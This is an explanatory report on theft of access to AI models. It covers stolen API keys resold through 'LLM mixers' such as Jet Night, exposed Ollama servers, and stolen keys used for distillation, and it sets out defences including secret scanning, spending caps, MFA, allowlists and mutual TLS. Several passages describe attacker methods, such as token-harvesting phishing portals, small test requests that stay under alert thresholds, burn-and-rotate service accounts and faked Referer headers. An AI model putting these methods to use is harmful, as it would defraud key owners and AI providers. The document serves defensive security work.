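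The fullest account of the trade is Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), published on November 2 with Mandiant, Google's incident-response business. Mandiant had investigated several cases that year at banks, retailers, and technology and transport companies in North America, South America and the Asia-Pacific region. In some cases, the fraudulent charges passed $100,000 in a single day. At some organisations the charges reached $1 million before anyone cut off the thieves, according to The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026).

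Attackers most often got in by stealing a cloud credential, such as a service account key, a GitHub token or a token for a logged-in session. A group that Google tracks as UNC6993 ran a fake portal for joining a group of LLM users. UNC6993 sent visitors from the portal to the real AI service, where they were already logged in, and told them to copy a block of data and paste it into the portal. The data included an active access token, so UNC6993 didn't need a password or a second factor.

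Thieves who harvested keys from public GitHub repositories first checked whether the keys worked. Markovic (2026), in *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills*, reports that they kept these test requests too small to set off the victim's alerts. Attackers inside a cloud account then searched code, logs and databases for more credentials. Even companies that didn't use AI could become victims. Sugue (2026), in *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills*, notes that in several incidents the attackers switched on AI services that the victim had never activated.

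Google found that one group often steals the keys and another sells access to them. It calls the sellers' services "LLM Mixers", which are gateways that hold many stolen keys. A subscriber sends a question to the gateway, which forwards it to the model's API with one of the keys and returns the answer. When a victim revokes a key, the gateway can switch to another.

One mixer, Jet Night, advertised unlimited use of the most advanced models for about $60 a month, when a comparable legitimate subscription cost between $100 and $250. An attacker who supplied it with stolen keys made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours, leaving one victim with a bill of nearly $1 million. The calls averaged almost $2 each, so subscribers were probably sending very long inputs, as coding agents do. Jet Night would have needed about 16,000 monthly subscriptions to pay that bill itself.

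Google infers from Jet Night's low price that the service can make a profit only with stolen keys. The price alone is weak evidence, since a reseller can also save money by secretly serving a cheaper model, as the fake Claude shop did. Several outages, which Jet Night announced on the messaging app Telegram, are stronger evidence. Google thinks they probably happened because victims discovered the theft and revoked their keys.

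Another attacker registered a web domain that resembled the name of one of the victim's internal machines, and used it to route the victim's AI access to a reseller called newapi.pro, whose customers used up the victim's quotas. A third attacker used a method Google calls "burn and rotate", creating service accounts, using them briefly and deleting them, while watching the cloud provider's billing page to see how much the victim owed.

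Google expects criminals to favour LLMjacking over cryptojacking from now on, as Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, reports.

### Model servers without a login

Thieves can use some models without a key. Companies and hobbyists run open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, on their own machines. Ollama, a popular free program for this, answers requests without asking for a credential. By default it accepts them only from the computer it runs on, so the missing login does little harm. To use the model from a second computer, people change the listening address from 127.0.0.1 ("this machine only") to 0.0.0.0 ("every network this machine is on"). Unless a firewall or router blocks outside traffic, anyone on the internet can then use the model. OffSeq's *Researchers Find 175,000 Publicly Exposed Ollama AI Servers Across 130 Countries* identifies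 this setting as the cause of the exposure.

Estimates of how many servers are exposed vary widely. *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys, gives the highest. Censys' earlier *Ollama Drama* (2025) gave a far lower figure. *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* (insecurestack, 2026) repeated a count that the security group Cisco Talos made using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

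| Who counted | When | Ollama servers | Method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cisco Talos | September 2025 | 1,139 | Shodan search |
| Censys | September 2025 | 10,600 | Scan of all ports; 1,500 servers answered a test question |
| SentinelLABS and Censys | 2026 | 175,000 | Unique hosts seen in 130 countries |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | About 25,000 | Same Shodan method as Talos |

A running total of unique hosts can include servers that were online only briefly, or count one home computer several times under different addresses, which may explain part of the gap. The two Shodan counts are easier to compare and suggest a 22-fold rise in seven months, though Shodan may also have become better at recognising Ollama. In the Censys figures, only about one in seven exposed servers answered a test question, so not every exposed server is usable.

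*Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild* (2025) tested what such servers allow. Ollama and Llamafile, a similar program, accepted more than 80% of unauthenticated requests, including requests to generate text and manage models. About 75% of attempts to list a server's models succeeded.

If the server runs an ordinary public model, the outsider gains only free computing, since they could have downloaded the model anyway. The owner loses more if the model is private and fine-tuned, meaning trained further on the owner's data. Suppose the furniture shop fine-tunes an open model on ten years of repair notes and leaves the server open. A competitor can find the model in the list, send it as many questions as the hardware can handle and train a copy on the answers. The server has no quotas to slow the copying and no accounts to identify the competitor. The competitor can also try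 to get the model to repeat pieces of the repair notes. Ollama's interface has a command for uploading a model to another server, so an outsider who can use it may be able to take the weights directly.

According to SC Media's *Internet-exposed Ollama AI servers widespread*, 48% of the 175,000 servers offered tool calling, which lets a model run code or contact other systems, so the danger can extend beyond the model. Pillar Security's *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* describes decoy AI servers that recorded 35,000 attack sessions. It also describes a campaign in which criminals found open servers, checked that they worked and resold access to them.

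### Stolen keys and stolen cards in distillation

Anthropic's September report links this trade to extraction. AI laboratories barred from Anthropic's models usually reach them through proxy services, also called "transfer stations", which relay requests and hide where they come from. The proxy services open thousands of accounts under false identities and pay with fake or stolen credit cards. They also use stolen API keys, which often belong to real companies or individuals.

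A stolen key gives a proxy service an established customer's permissions, limits and reputation, and the provider bills that customer for the usage. With a stolen card, the service opens a new account instead. This account has its own quota but no history, so the provider may give it low limits and watch it closely. Once the cardholder disputes the charge, the provider may also lose the payment for outputs it has already supplied.

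The key also hides the thief, because the provider logs every request made with it under the rightful owner's account. Suppose the furniture shop sends 5,000 questions a day, and a thief adds 500 from a rented server in the same country. The provider sees a 10% rise in traffic, which could easily come from a sale. The thief's questions may be about mathematics instead of furniture, but the shop could also have started a homework service. To tell the difference, the provider has to look at the content of the questions or ask the shop.

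Some thieves try to hide their requests among those of the key's owner. Anthropic describes a French-speaking hacktivist who, in the spring of 2026, scanned public containers (packaged programs that others can download and run) for API keys. The hacktivist's software rotated requests among the stolen keys so that the requests would blend in with the owners' traffic. The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen keys.

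Free queries matter to an extractor because a distillation dataset can need hundreds of thousands of answers or more. The attacker who supplied Jet Night made more calls in eight hours than the roughly 400,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to the electronics company Xiaomi over 20 days. But Anthropic's largest case, which it attributed to Alibaba, involved more than 151 million exchanges. At 500,000 calls per victim, a thief would need about 300 victims to match that.

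Anthropic doesn't state what share of distillation traffic used stolen keys. The campaigns it describes ran mostly through large numbers of fraudulent accounts, so stolen keys seem to supplement those accounts. The use of stolen keys may be growing, though, since Anthropic reports that fraudulent resellers increasingly rely on stolen access, most commonly keys that customers have exposed by accident.

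A laboratory can also benefit from stolen keys without sending any queries. Proxy operators often save their users' conversations with the models and sell them as training data. If an operator uses a stolen key, the key's owner pays to generate the conversations that the laboratory buys. Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had bought conversations from data vendors who got them through proxy operators, though it didn't link those conversations to stolen keys.

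### Scanning, spending caps and alerts

Secret scanning is meant to find leaked keys before thieves do. It works best when a provider gives its keys a recognisable format, such as Anthropic's "sk-ant-" prefix. GitHub searches code for strings in these formats, and cloud providers such as Google Cloud and Microsoft's Azure respond to public leaks by disabling the key, notifying its owner or both. Automatic revocation is fast, but it stops the customer's program until someone installs a new key.

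A scanner that reads only source code misses a key that a build tool adds later, so developers also need to scan the finished website or app. After Demir and colleagues wrote to the owners of exposed keys, the number of OpenAI keys still on the affected sites fell from 153 to 44 within two weeks. Many owners removed a key from the page without revoking it, which left the key unsafe because copies of the page survive in caches and archives. Across all the services, the number of exposed keys halved in that time, but the number of working keys fell by only 26%, from 1,175 to 865. Nearly six months after the first letters, 660 still worked.

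Revocation may also come too late. A thief who has used a cloud login to create more keys or a new user keeps access after the first credential is revoked, until the victim finds and removes everything the thief added. Even short-lived credentials don't help if malware on the machine keeps collecting new ones.

*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* evaluates a design for agents that keeps keys in a separate vault. The model can request an action that needs a key but never receives the key, so nobody can get the model to repeat it.

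A spending cap limits the damage from a theft that nobody has noticed. The provider adds up the cost of the customer's requests and refuses more once the total reaches the cap. If the Jet Night supplier spent the victim's money at an even rate, a cap of $1,000 a day would have stopped the calls after about half a minute and about 500 answers. But the provider has to enforce the cap immediately. If it updated the total only every ten minutes, the bill could reach about $20,000 before the calls stopped.

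Caps have other weaknesses. When a thief reaches the daily cap, the customer's own program stops too, so a shop may set its cap well above its normal spending to get through busy days. A patient thief can then use the difference without reaching the cap. Someone who controls the whole cloud account may be able to raise the cap or remove it. Google recommends separate quotas for each model as well as overall caps, and keys that work only with the models their owners need. A key limited to a cheap model is of little use to someone who wants to distil an expensive one.

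Alerts rely on differences between the thief's behaviour and the customer's. Google advises companies to treat any unauthorised activation of an AI service as a critical security incident, which makes sense because a company that has never used Bedrock has no normal Bedrock traffic that could mask a thief's. AWS's *Resource Hijacking* notes that CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records the actions of anyone who uses stolen credentials to run models on Bedrock. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock Foundation Model Enumeration Followed by Invocation via Long-Term Key* describes a rule that searches these records and raises an alert when someone uses a long-term key to list the available models and then calls one within 15 minutes. This pattern is unusual because most legitimate programs use short-lived credentials, and a program in regular use seldom needs to look up which models exist. A thief who already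 knows which model to call can skip the list, and then only the amount or content of the queries may look unusual.

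## Two-step authentication for the accounts behind the keys

Two-step authentication protects the console account but not the API keys that people create there. A thief who has stolen the manager's console password still needs the second proof to create a new key, but one who has copied the furniture shop's existing key can use it without logging in.

A two-step login requires two proofs, while a two-factor login requires two different kinds of proof. The kinds are something the user knows (a password), something the user has (a phone or a security key) and something the user is (a fingerprint). A password followed by a security question is two steps but one factor, and a fake website can collect both answers. Using a fingerprint to unlock a secret key on a phone combines two factors in one step. Multi-factor authentication (MFA) means two or more factors. Companies use these terms loosely,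 so customers can learn little about a feature's strength from its name.

### How attackers get past a password

In credential stuffing, attackers take usernames and passwords from a breach at one website and try them on others. If the shop's manager uses the same password for a gardening forum and the console, a breach at the forum lets attackers log in to the console. In password spraying, attackers try a few very common passwords on thousands of accounts, so that no account has enough failed logins to be locked. Attackers automate both methods with software, so each attempt takes very little effort.

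Phishing tricks the owner into giving up the password, usually on a fake login page. Password-stealing malware records typing on the victim's computer or copies the passwords saved in the browser. A long password used nowhere else defeats credential stuffing and password spraying, but phishing and malware can steal it as easily as a short one. A second step is supposed to make a stolen password useless on its own.

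### Codes and prompts

The oldest common method is a code sent by text message. The server picks a random number, sends it to the phone on file and compares it with what the user types. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) require the code to have at least six digits, expire within ten minutes and work only once. The weak point is the phone company. In a SIM swap, an attacker persuades or bribes the company's staff to move the victim's number to another SIM card, and then receives the victim's codes.

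An authenticator app doesn't depend on the phone number. During setup, the server creates a random secret and shows it as a square barcode, which the app scans and stores. The app and the server can then calculate the same codes without contacting each other. M'Raihi (2005), in *HOTP Algorithm*, also known as RFC 4226, gives the formula:

```
HOTP(K, C) = Truncate(HMAC-SHA-1(K, C))
```

K is the secret and C is a counter that goes up by one with every code. The HMAC, the same kind of keyed hash that signs API requests, is 20 bytes long, so the Truncate step reduces it to something a person can type. The standard includes test values. With the secret "12345678901234567890" and the counter at 0, the calculation runs as follows:

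```
HMAC             = cc93cf18508d94934c64b65d8ba7667fb7cde4b0
last hex digit   = 0, so take four bytes starting at byte 0
four bytes       = cc93cf18
without top bit  = 4c93cf18 = 1,284,755,224
last six digits  = 755224
```

Most apps use a variant called TOTP, which replaces the counter with the time. M'Raihi sketches this idea in an appendix, dividing the number of seconds since the start of 1970 by a fixed step. With the usual step of 30 seconds, the count at noon UTC on 10 September 2026 was 1,789,041,600 / 30 = 59,634,720, and the code changed half a minute later.

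An attacker who has the password but not the secret can still guess. The chance of success is approximately

```
s × v / 10^d
```

where v is the number of guesses, d is the number of digits, and s is the number of different codes that the server would accept at that moment. (Servers often accept the previous and next codes as well, because clocks drift.) Three guesses at a six-digit code therefore succeed 3 times in a million, or 9 times in a million if the server accepts three codes.

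NIST requires services to disable an authentication method after at most 100 consecutive failures. An attacker who makes 100 guesses at a six-digit code has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting into an account if the server accepts only one code at a time. But an attacker with stolen passwords for 10,000 accounts could make 100 guesses at each and expect to get into one of them, so a service that holds valuable accounts should set the limit much lower.

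The server also has to store the secret in a usable form, as it does for signed API requests, so a thief who copies the secrets can calculate every user's codes.

An attacker can defeat both kinds of code by relaying the login. Suppose the manager types the console password into a fake page, which passes it to the real site. When the real site prompts for a code, the fake page requests it from the manager and forwards it before it expires, which logs the attacker in. For this reason, NIST doesn't consider any method that requires typing a code to be resistant to phishing.

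With a push prompt, the user taps "approve" on a phone instead of typing a code. An attacker who has the password can keep trying to log in, sending a prompt each time, until the owner approves one to stop the prompts. NIST no longer accepts prompts that need only a tap. The user must copy a number from one screen to the other, and picking it from a short list doesn't count because the user might guess right. A fake login page can still trick the user by displaying the real site's number.

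### Passkeys and security keys

A passkey is a private key that a phone, computer or password manager holds for one website. A security key is a small device, often with a USB plug, that can hold such private keys in its own hardware. Both use a standard called WebAuthn:

1. When the manager registers, the device creates a private key and a public key for the site's address, and the site stores the public key.
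2. At each login, the site sends a challenge, which is a new random number.
3. The browser passes the challenge to the device together with the address of the site that the manager is actually visiting.
4. The manager touches the device or unlocks it with a fingerprint or PIN. The device finds the private key for that address and signs the challenge and the address.
5. The site checks the signature with the public key. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

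Suppose the manager lands on a perfect copy of the login page at a slightly different address. The fake site can fetch a genuine challenge from the provider and relay it. But the browser gives the device the fake site's address, and the device has no key for that address. Even if the manager had created one, the signature would contain the wrong address and the provider would reject it. This meets NIST's test for phishing resistance because it doesn't rely on the user's vigilance.

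The site stores only public keys, so a stolen database doesn't help anyone log in. An eavesdropper can't reuse an old signature either, since the next login has a new challenge.

Many passkeys sync between a person's devices through a cloud account. This makes a lost phone much less of a problem, but someone who takes over the cloud account may get the passkeys too. A hardware security key never releases its private key, so an attacker has to steal the device.

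The protection also depends on which other login methods the site accepts. According to OpenAI's *Managing multi-factor authentication (MFA)*, a login starts with the most secure method the user has enabled, but the user can choose any of the others. If the manager adds a passkey but leaves text messages switched on, an attacker can still use a fake page to request the text code.

### What Microsoft and Google measured

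*How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (Meyer, Burt and colleagues, 2023) compared business accounts with and without MFA in Microsoft's login system. Specialists examined a sample of accounts that had shown suspicious activity between April and September 2022. They confirmed 1,525 break-ins at accounts with MFA and 15,195 at accounts without it. The researchers then used random samples of all accounts to estimate how many break-ins the specialists had missed. They estimated that attackers had got into 0.0079% of the accounts with MFA and 1.0071% of those without it, a 99.2% reduction in risk.

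That figure depends heavily on the scaling. The researchers in effect multiplied the confirmed break-ins by about 39 for accounts with MFA and by about 466 for the rest, which turned a tenfold difference into a more than hundredfold one. With equal multipliers, the reduction would be about 90%. The two groups probably also differed in other ways, since a company that turns on MFA is likely to be more careful in general.

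Meyer and colleagues also looked at 7,861 accounts with MFA where they could confirm that attackers had tried a leaked password. This is a more direct test of MFA, because the attackers already had the password. MFA stopped 98.6% of the attacks. Text messages failed in 1.66% of cases, and Microsoft's authenticator app failed in just under 1%, whether it used codes or prompts. But the study pools all attackers, and those who try leaked passwords in bulk have little reason to spend much time on any one account.

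An earlier study, *Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019), did separate attackers by method. It used Google's records from February to May 2018. When a login looked suspicious, Google issued a challenge, which is a request for extra proof of identity. The researchers identified 300,000 challenges to bots, 50,867 to phishers and 453 to attackers who had singled out their victims. The table gives the share of challenges that attackers didn't pass, with margins of error in percentage points.

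| Challenge | Bots | Phishers | Targeted attackers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Security key | 100% ± 25 | 100% ± 28 | Stopped both of two attacks |
| Prompt on a phone | 100% ± 1 | 99% ± 1 | 90% ± 9 |
| Code from an app | 100% ± 3 | 94% ± 7 | – |
| Code by text message | 100% ± 1 | 96% ± 1 | 76% ± 6 |
| Code to a backup email address | 100% ± 1 | 92% ± 3 | – |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% ± 16 | 26% ± 1 | 50% ± 20 |
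| Naming the last login location | 100% ± 28 | 10% ± 2 | – |

Text codes stopped every bot in the sample but let through about a quarter of the targeted attempts. The evidence for security keys is much weaker than it looks from the round numbers, because the margins of error are wide, and the case for them depends more on how they work. App codes and text codes performed too similarly against phishers to rank.

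Prompts did better than text codes, probably because Google's prompts showed the device and location of the login attempt, so some victims noticed something was wrong. Attackers may since have reduced that advantage by bombarding people with prompts.

The prevention rates may be too high or too low for a provider's console today. Doerfler and colleagues counted a challenge as prevention even if the attacker skipped it to look for an easier one, as phishers did with 45% of the phone prompts. Some bots may only have been checking whether passwords worked. The data on targeted attacks covers only 214 accounts that Google already knew to be victims, so it may miss the most skilful attackers.

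An attacker who wants a console account may well resemble the targeted group, since a business account with high limits can be worth a lot of work, as the Jet Night case suggests. Of the methods in the table, only the questions about phone numbers and locations look less suitable for such an account than text codes.

Stronger methods also keep some honest users out. In a Google (2019) experiment, 38% of users didn't have their phone to hand when challenged. In Doerfler and colleagues' data, only 35% of ordinary users who got an unexpected phone prompt on a familiar device passed it, compared with 76% of users who had turned on two-factor authentication. The 35% is probably too low, because a "Skip" button appeared after five seconds. Still, more than 97% of users got into their accounts soon after seeing a challenge.

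### Stolen sessions and account recovery

After a login, the site gives the browser a session cookie, a random secret that saves the user from logging in again on every page. An ordinary session cookie is a bearer credential, like an API key. An attacker who copies it with malware can enter the console without a password or a second step, even if the owner logged in with a passkey. An attacker who relays a login through a fake site also gets a cookie, because the real site sends it to the fake one.

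Short sessions limit how long a stolen session is useful, but an intruder needs only a minute to create an API key that lasts for months. NIST mentions a newer defence, device-bound session credentials, in which the browser proves that it holds a secret without sending it, much as DPoP does for API tokens. The browser can keep the secret in protected storage, which makes it harder for malware to copy.

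Turning on MFA after a break-in may not lock the intruder out. At OpenAI, enabling MFA doesn't end existing sessions, so the customer also has to choose "Log out of all devices" and revoke any keys the intruder created. The logout can take up to 30 minutes.

Attackers can also try to get around a strong login through account recovery, which most services offer because people lose phones and security keys. If a service resets accounts by email, the account is only as safe as the mailbox. In a study by Doerfler and colleagues, phishers passed 8% of the challenges that sent a code to a backup email address, and the researchers think some of these phishers had already broken into the backup account.

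For accounts with two factors, NIST asks for more than one proof during recovery. The user can present two recovery codes obtained in different ways, or one code and a login method they still have. If the service checked the user's identity at sign-up, it can repeat that check instead. The service must also notify the account's owner of every recovery so that they can object if they didn't request it.

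OpenAI's standard procedure starts with verification by its support staff, which can take a few days. The customer can then log in once by email and has to add a working backup method or turn MFA off. OpenAI allows this only once per account. In principle, someone who controls the mailbox and fools the support staff can get past every method on the account, including a passkey.

OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes an optional setting for ChatGPT and Codex that closes this route. It replaces passwords with passkeys or security keys, shortens sessions and turns off recovery by email and text message. Support staff can't restore access either, so a user who loses every passkey, security key and recovery key is locked out permanently.

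### NIST's rules

NIST's guidelines are mainly for US federal agencies, but other organisations can use them as a benchmark. NIST finished the current edition, SP 800-63 Revision 4, in July 2025. It is the first major revision since 2017 and sets three levels of assurance for logins.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proof | One factor is enough | Two factors | Two factors, including a cryptographic key |
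| Phishing-resistant login | Optional | The service must offer it | The user must use it |
| Synchronised passkeys | Allowed | Allowed | Not allowed |
| Longest session | 30 days, recommended | 24 hours, recommended | 12 hours, required |
| Longest idle time | No rule | 1 hour, recommended | 15 minutes, recommended |

At level 2, federal agencies must go further than the general rule and require their staff, contractors and partners to use phishing-resistant logins. Passwords must have at least 15 characters if used alone, or eight if used with a second factor.

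NIST bars services from sending second-step codes by email because an attacker may need only a password to read the mailbox. It still permits text messages, but as a "restricted" method. A service that uses them must warn users of the risks, offer an unrestricted alternative and have a plan in case NIST stops permitting them.

These levels measure protection against theft. NIST states that they aren't intended to stop users who willingly share their credentials, and that few technical controls can detect such sharing. They also don't hinder an account holder who is distilling the model, because that person already has both factors. Because TOTP is a formula, one program can store the secrets of ten thousand accounts and calculate all their codes.

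Requiring a phone number for each account is a bigger obstacle to an account network. Bots in Doerfler and colleagues' data never passed a challenge that required a code sent to any phone, probably because phone numbers are expensive to get in bulk. NIST lets services limit how many accounts share one device, to prevent large-scale fraud. So although text-message codes protect a valuable account poorly, they can still make it more expensive to open thousands of accounts.

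### Console logins at the end of 2026

Amazon and Google require a second step for some console accounts. In June 2025, AWS finished rolling out its multi-factor authentication (MFA) requirement for root users, the logins with full access that come with each AWS account (AWS, 2025). Root users must register an MFA method within 35 days of first trying to sign in to the console. For IAM users, the separate logins that a customer creates for its staff, AWS only recommends MFA, preferably with passkeys or security keys. MFA is on by default in IAM Identity Center, a newer system for staff logins (AWS, *Use multi-factor authentication with your identities*). An engineer who creates Bedrock keys as an IAM user can therefore still sign in with only a password, even if the company's root user is well protected.

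Google is introducing its two-step authentication requirement in stages. Google Cloud scheduled it for autumn 2026 for company accounts whose passwords Google manages. For newly created organisations, it begins 30 days after setup. Companies that log in through their own identity system still have no date, although Google Cloud originally planned to include them by the end of 2025.

OpenAI leaves MFA to each user, and administrators can't enforce it for an API organisation. If the shop has five developers who can create keys, the manager has to ask each of them to turn it on. The setting covers both ChatGPT and the API console, and the available methods are an authenticator app, push prompts, codes by text message or WhatsApp, and passkeys.

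The company is stricter about Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme that gives vetted security researchers more capable and less restricted models. Individual members have had to use Advanced Account Security since June 2026. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reports that since September they have also needed a passkey stored in hardware, and that members without one go back to standard models.

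Anthropic's console has no passwords. Users log in with a Google account, an emailed link or their employer's single sign-on, which uses one company login for many services. This prevents credential stuffing and password spraying against the console itself, but Anthropic's *Log in to your Console account* describes no second step of Anthropic's own. Any second step has to come from Google, the employer or the email service, so an organization that uses emailed links should turn on MFA for its mailboxes. If a user opens the link on a different device, Anthropic displays a code to type on the device where the login began, and a phisher can ask the user for that code.

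A provider could also ask for a fresh second step whenever someone creates a key. This would stop a thief who has only a copied session cookie from using it to create a lasting credential. The login instructions from OpenAI and Anthropic mention no such check, and Google Cloud's requirement applies to logging in. AWS lets customers write policies that require MFA for specific actions, so a customer could at least stop engineers without MFA from creating Bedrock keys.

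## Allowlists for addresses, websites, devices and apps

An allowlist can stop a thief who has already copied an API key, which a second login step can't do. The provider refuses the key unless the request comes from a listed address, website, device or app. Each kind of list relies on a different sign of where the request came from, and some of these signs are very easy to fake.

### Network addresses

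An ordinary (IPv4) internet address is a 32-bit number, which people write as four numbers from 0 to 255. A customer can list single addresses or ranges. In the usual notation for a range, the number after the slash gives how many bits at the start of the address have to match. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* gives the example 203.0.113.0/24. This fixes the first 24 bits, so only the last number can vary and the range contains 2^8 = 256 addresses:

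```
listed range    203.0.113.0/24    first 24 bits: 203.0.113

request from    203.0.113.77      first 24 bits: 203.0.113    accepted
request from    203.0.114.77      first 24 bits: 203.0.114    refused
```

Suppose the furniture shop's server sends its requests from 203.0.113.10, and the shop puts only that address on its allowlist. A thief copies the shop's key and tries it from a rented server elsewhere. OpenAI compares the connection's source address with the list and returns a 401 error with the code "ip_not_authorized", even though the key is valid.

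The thief can't get around this by claiming the shop's address. Before a web server reads a request, the two machines exchange messages to set up a connection, and the server sends its reply to the claimed address. The thief never receives that reply, so the connection fails. The thief therefore needs a machine that shares the listed address, such as the shop's own server after a malware infection. This holds only if the server checks the address of the connection itself. Some servers behind a gateway instead read the address from a header called X-Forwarded-For, and callers can write anything there unless the gateway overwrites it.

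More machines may share that address than the customer realises. Most offices use network address translation (NAT), in which a router gives many machines one public address. The shop's till might be 10.0.0.7 inside the shop, but the provider sees only the router's address. OpenAI tells customers to look up their address as it appears after any NAT, VPN or proxy. Anthropic's *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting*, which covers the Enterprise plan, gives 10.0.0.0/8 as a sample range, which is odd because networks use those addresses only internally.

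Cloud platforms can have the same problem on a larger scale, because many of them send different customers' traffic through the same addresses. Anthropic's *Network requirements* describes a case in the opposite direction, where Claude connects to a customer's database. The request comes from 160.79.104.0/21, a range of 2,048 addresses that Anthropic's services share. Anthropic has no dedicated addresses for individual customers, so a database that accepts this range accepts requests from all of Anthropic's infrastructure. The database then has to use its own password to distinguish one Anthropic customer from another.

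Addresses also change. A developer who works at home one day and on a train the next uses two addresses, neither of them the office's. The usual solution is a VPN that sends all staff traffic through a company server with a fixed address. Programs in the cloud need a gateway with a fixed outgoing address, or they may lose access when the platform moves them.

Such failures can puzzle developers. In *401 ip_not_authorized on Render*, a post on OpenAI's forum, Nik_24 reported that a key worked on a local computer but failed from the cloud host Render, although no allowlist was visible in the settings. At OpenAI, managing the list requires a permission that comes with the organisation owner's role, so other developers may be blocked by a list they can't see. OpenAI advises customers to test a new list on one non-critical project first. A project's own list replaces the organisation's list instead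 of adding to it, so a loose project list can override a strict organisation list.

OpenAI allows up to 50 addresses or ranges in a list. Anthropic introduced a similar list for its console customers in November 2026. It is still in beta and allows up to 1,000 entries per organisation (*Claude Platform release notes*, 2026). On the Enterprise plan, customers send their ranges to Anthropic, which enters them, and any office the customer forgets may lose access. OpenAI's *IP allowlisting for ChatGPT* describes two further lists, one for ChatGPT workspaces and one for the interface that companies use to audit them. A company that uses all these services has to keep several lists up to date.

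### Private endpoints

A private endpoint gives the model API an address inside the customer's cloud network, such as 10.0.1.5. The cloud platform carries requests from that network to the model without using the public internet. Microsoft's instructions for its Azure cloud include an option for private DNS, the directory that turns names into addresses, so programs inside the network can find the endpoint by name.

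The public endpoint stays open after a customer creates a private one. *Securely accessing an Azure OpenAI model from an Azure Logic Apps* (2026) includes a separate step to close it, in which the customer sets public access to "Disabled". Azure then rejects every call from outside the private network, including calls from developers' computers and from the web page where they try out models. If the customer skips this step, a thief can still use a stolen key at the public endpoint.

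OpenAI's *Private Link* offers private endpoints for OpenAI's API, but only from Azure. Programs on AWS or Google Cloud first need a private connection into Azure. OpenAI has to approve each Azure subscription. Every request still needs a normal credential because Private Link changes only the network path. It doesn't work with OpenAI's IP allowlist or with mutual TLS. The setup steps don't include turning off public access, so a customer who wants protection against stolen keys would need to ask OpenAI whether the keys still work at the public address.

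### Websites

When a page's script calls another site, the browser normally adds an Origin header with the page's domain. It may also add a Referer header (spelled this way in the HTTP standard), which can give the page's full address. Google Cloud's *Manage API keys* explains how to limit a key to certain websites by listing the referrers it accepts. The entry "*.example.com" covers every site whose name ends in ".example.com". Customers can also list a single page, but some browsers send only the domain to other sites, so the key fails for people using those browsers.

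Browsers don't let a page's script change these headers, so the headers show the site's real domain. If another furniture shop copied the key into its own website, its visitors' browsers would send that shop's domain and Google would refuse the requests. But outside a browser, the caller writes the whole request. A thief can add one line to a script to make requests appear to come from the first shop's website, and anyone who extracts a model is almost certainly using a script.

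Limiting a Gemini key to the website of Google AI Studio, Google's page for trying out models, stops only programs that don't send the right header. Google Cloud overstates this protection in its advice on securing Gemini keys, claiming that the limit will prevent automated programs from using the key.

By default, a browser doesn't let a script on one website read another site's replies. This stops a malicious page from reading a visitor's email through the visitor's logged-in session. A server can use CORS (cross-origin resource sharing) to relax the rule for websites that it names. Developers sometimes mistake CORS for access control, but the browser enforces the rule only to protect its user. A strict CORS setting on a model API doesn't keep out a thief who uses a program outside the browser, because that program can ignore the rule.

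Anthropic uses the Origin header mainly to discourage developers from putting keys in web pages. Its API accepts direct requests from browsers only if they include a header with "dangerous" in its name. For organisations that have a zero data retention agreement or use Anthropic's auditing interface, the API rejects any request with an Origin header, even if the key is valid. A page with a key in its code then doesn't work, so the developer has a reason to remove the key. But if the page has already been public, a thief can use the key in a script that sends no Origin header.

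### Keeping the key on the server

The safer arrangement, in which the shop's own server holds the key, is called a backend proxy. It works as follows:

1. The visitor's browser sends a question to the shop's server.
2. The server checks the visitor's session and counts the visitor's recent questions.
3. The server adds the shop's instructions and chooses the model.
4. The server sends the model provider a new request with the shop's key.
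5. The server passes the answer back to the browser.

Anthropic warns developers not to forward the browser's original request in step 4, because it still contains the Origin header and the API may reject it. A proxy also makes an IP allowlist practical, since all requests come from the shop's server instead of thousands of visitors.

Without step 2, anyone could use the proxy as a free model API at the shop's expense, much like the app servers that *LM-Scout* found open to outsiders. A competitor could also use the proxy to extract the shop's assistant, and the model provider would see only the shop's key and address. Since October 2026, Anthropic has let customers label each request with a profile of the end customer behind it, so Anthropic can restrict one end customer without cutting off the whole organisation.

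Some features, such as live voice conversations, work better if the browser connects to the provider directly. For these, the shop's server can get a short-lived token and give it to the browser. A visitor can copy the token, but it expires within minutes and allows only what that feature needs. The visitor can ask for another, so the shop's server still has to limit how many tokens each visitor gets.

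### Devices with their own certificates

Mutual TLS relies on a much stronger sign than a header, because the device has to prove that it holds a private key. OpenAI's *Mutual TLS* lets customers decide which certificates to trust. For the furniture shop, the process would run as follows:

1. The shop sets up its own certificate authority, which consists of a private key for signing certificates and a root certificate with the matching public key. It uploads the root certificate to OpenAI and activates it.
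2. The shop's web server generates its own private and public keys. The shop's authority signs a certificate for the public key under the name "website-assistant".
3. When the web server connects to OpenAI, the two sides exchange fresh random values. OpenAI sends its certificate and requests the web server's.
4. The web server sends its certificate. It also signs a hash of all the messages exchanged so far with its private key.
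5. OpenAI checks the signature against the certificate, then checks that the certificate is still valid and leads back to the shop's root. The shop can add a filter, for example to accept only certificates from its "Production" unit.
6. OpenAI checks the API key as usual.

A thief can't connect with a copied certificate or an old signature, because step 4 requires a new signature for every connection. After the shop activates its root certificate, OpenAI requires both a certificate and an API key for every request, so a key leaked in public code does not work without the certificate. xAI's *mTLS Authentication* describes a similar option that enterprise customers can request.

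If the shop stores the private key in a file next to the API key, malware can copy both. The shop can prevent this by creating the private key inside a chip that signs messages but never releases the key. Many PCs have such a chip, called a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), and data centres use larger devices called hardware security modules. As with DPoP, malware on the machine can still use the chip to sign messages, but the thief loses access when the shop removes the malware.

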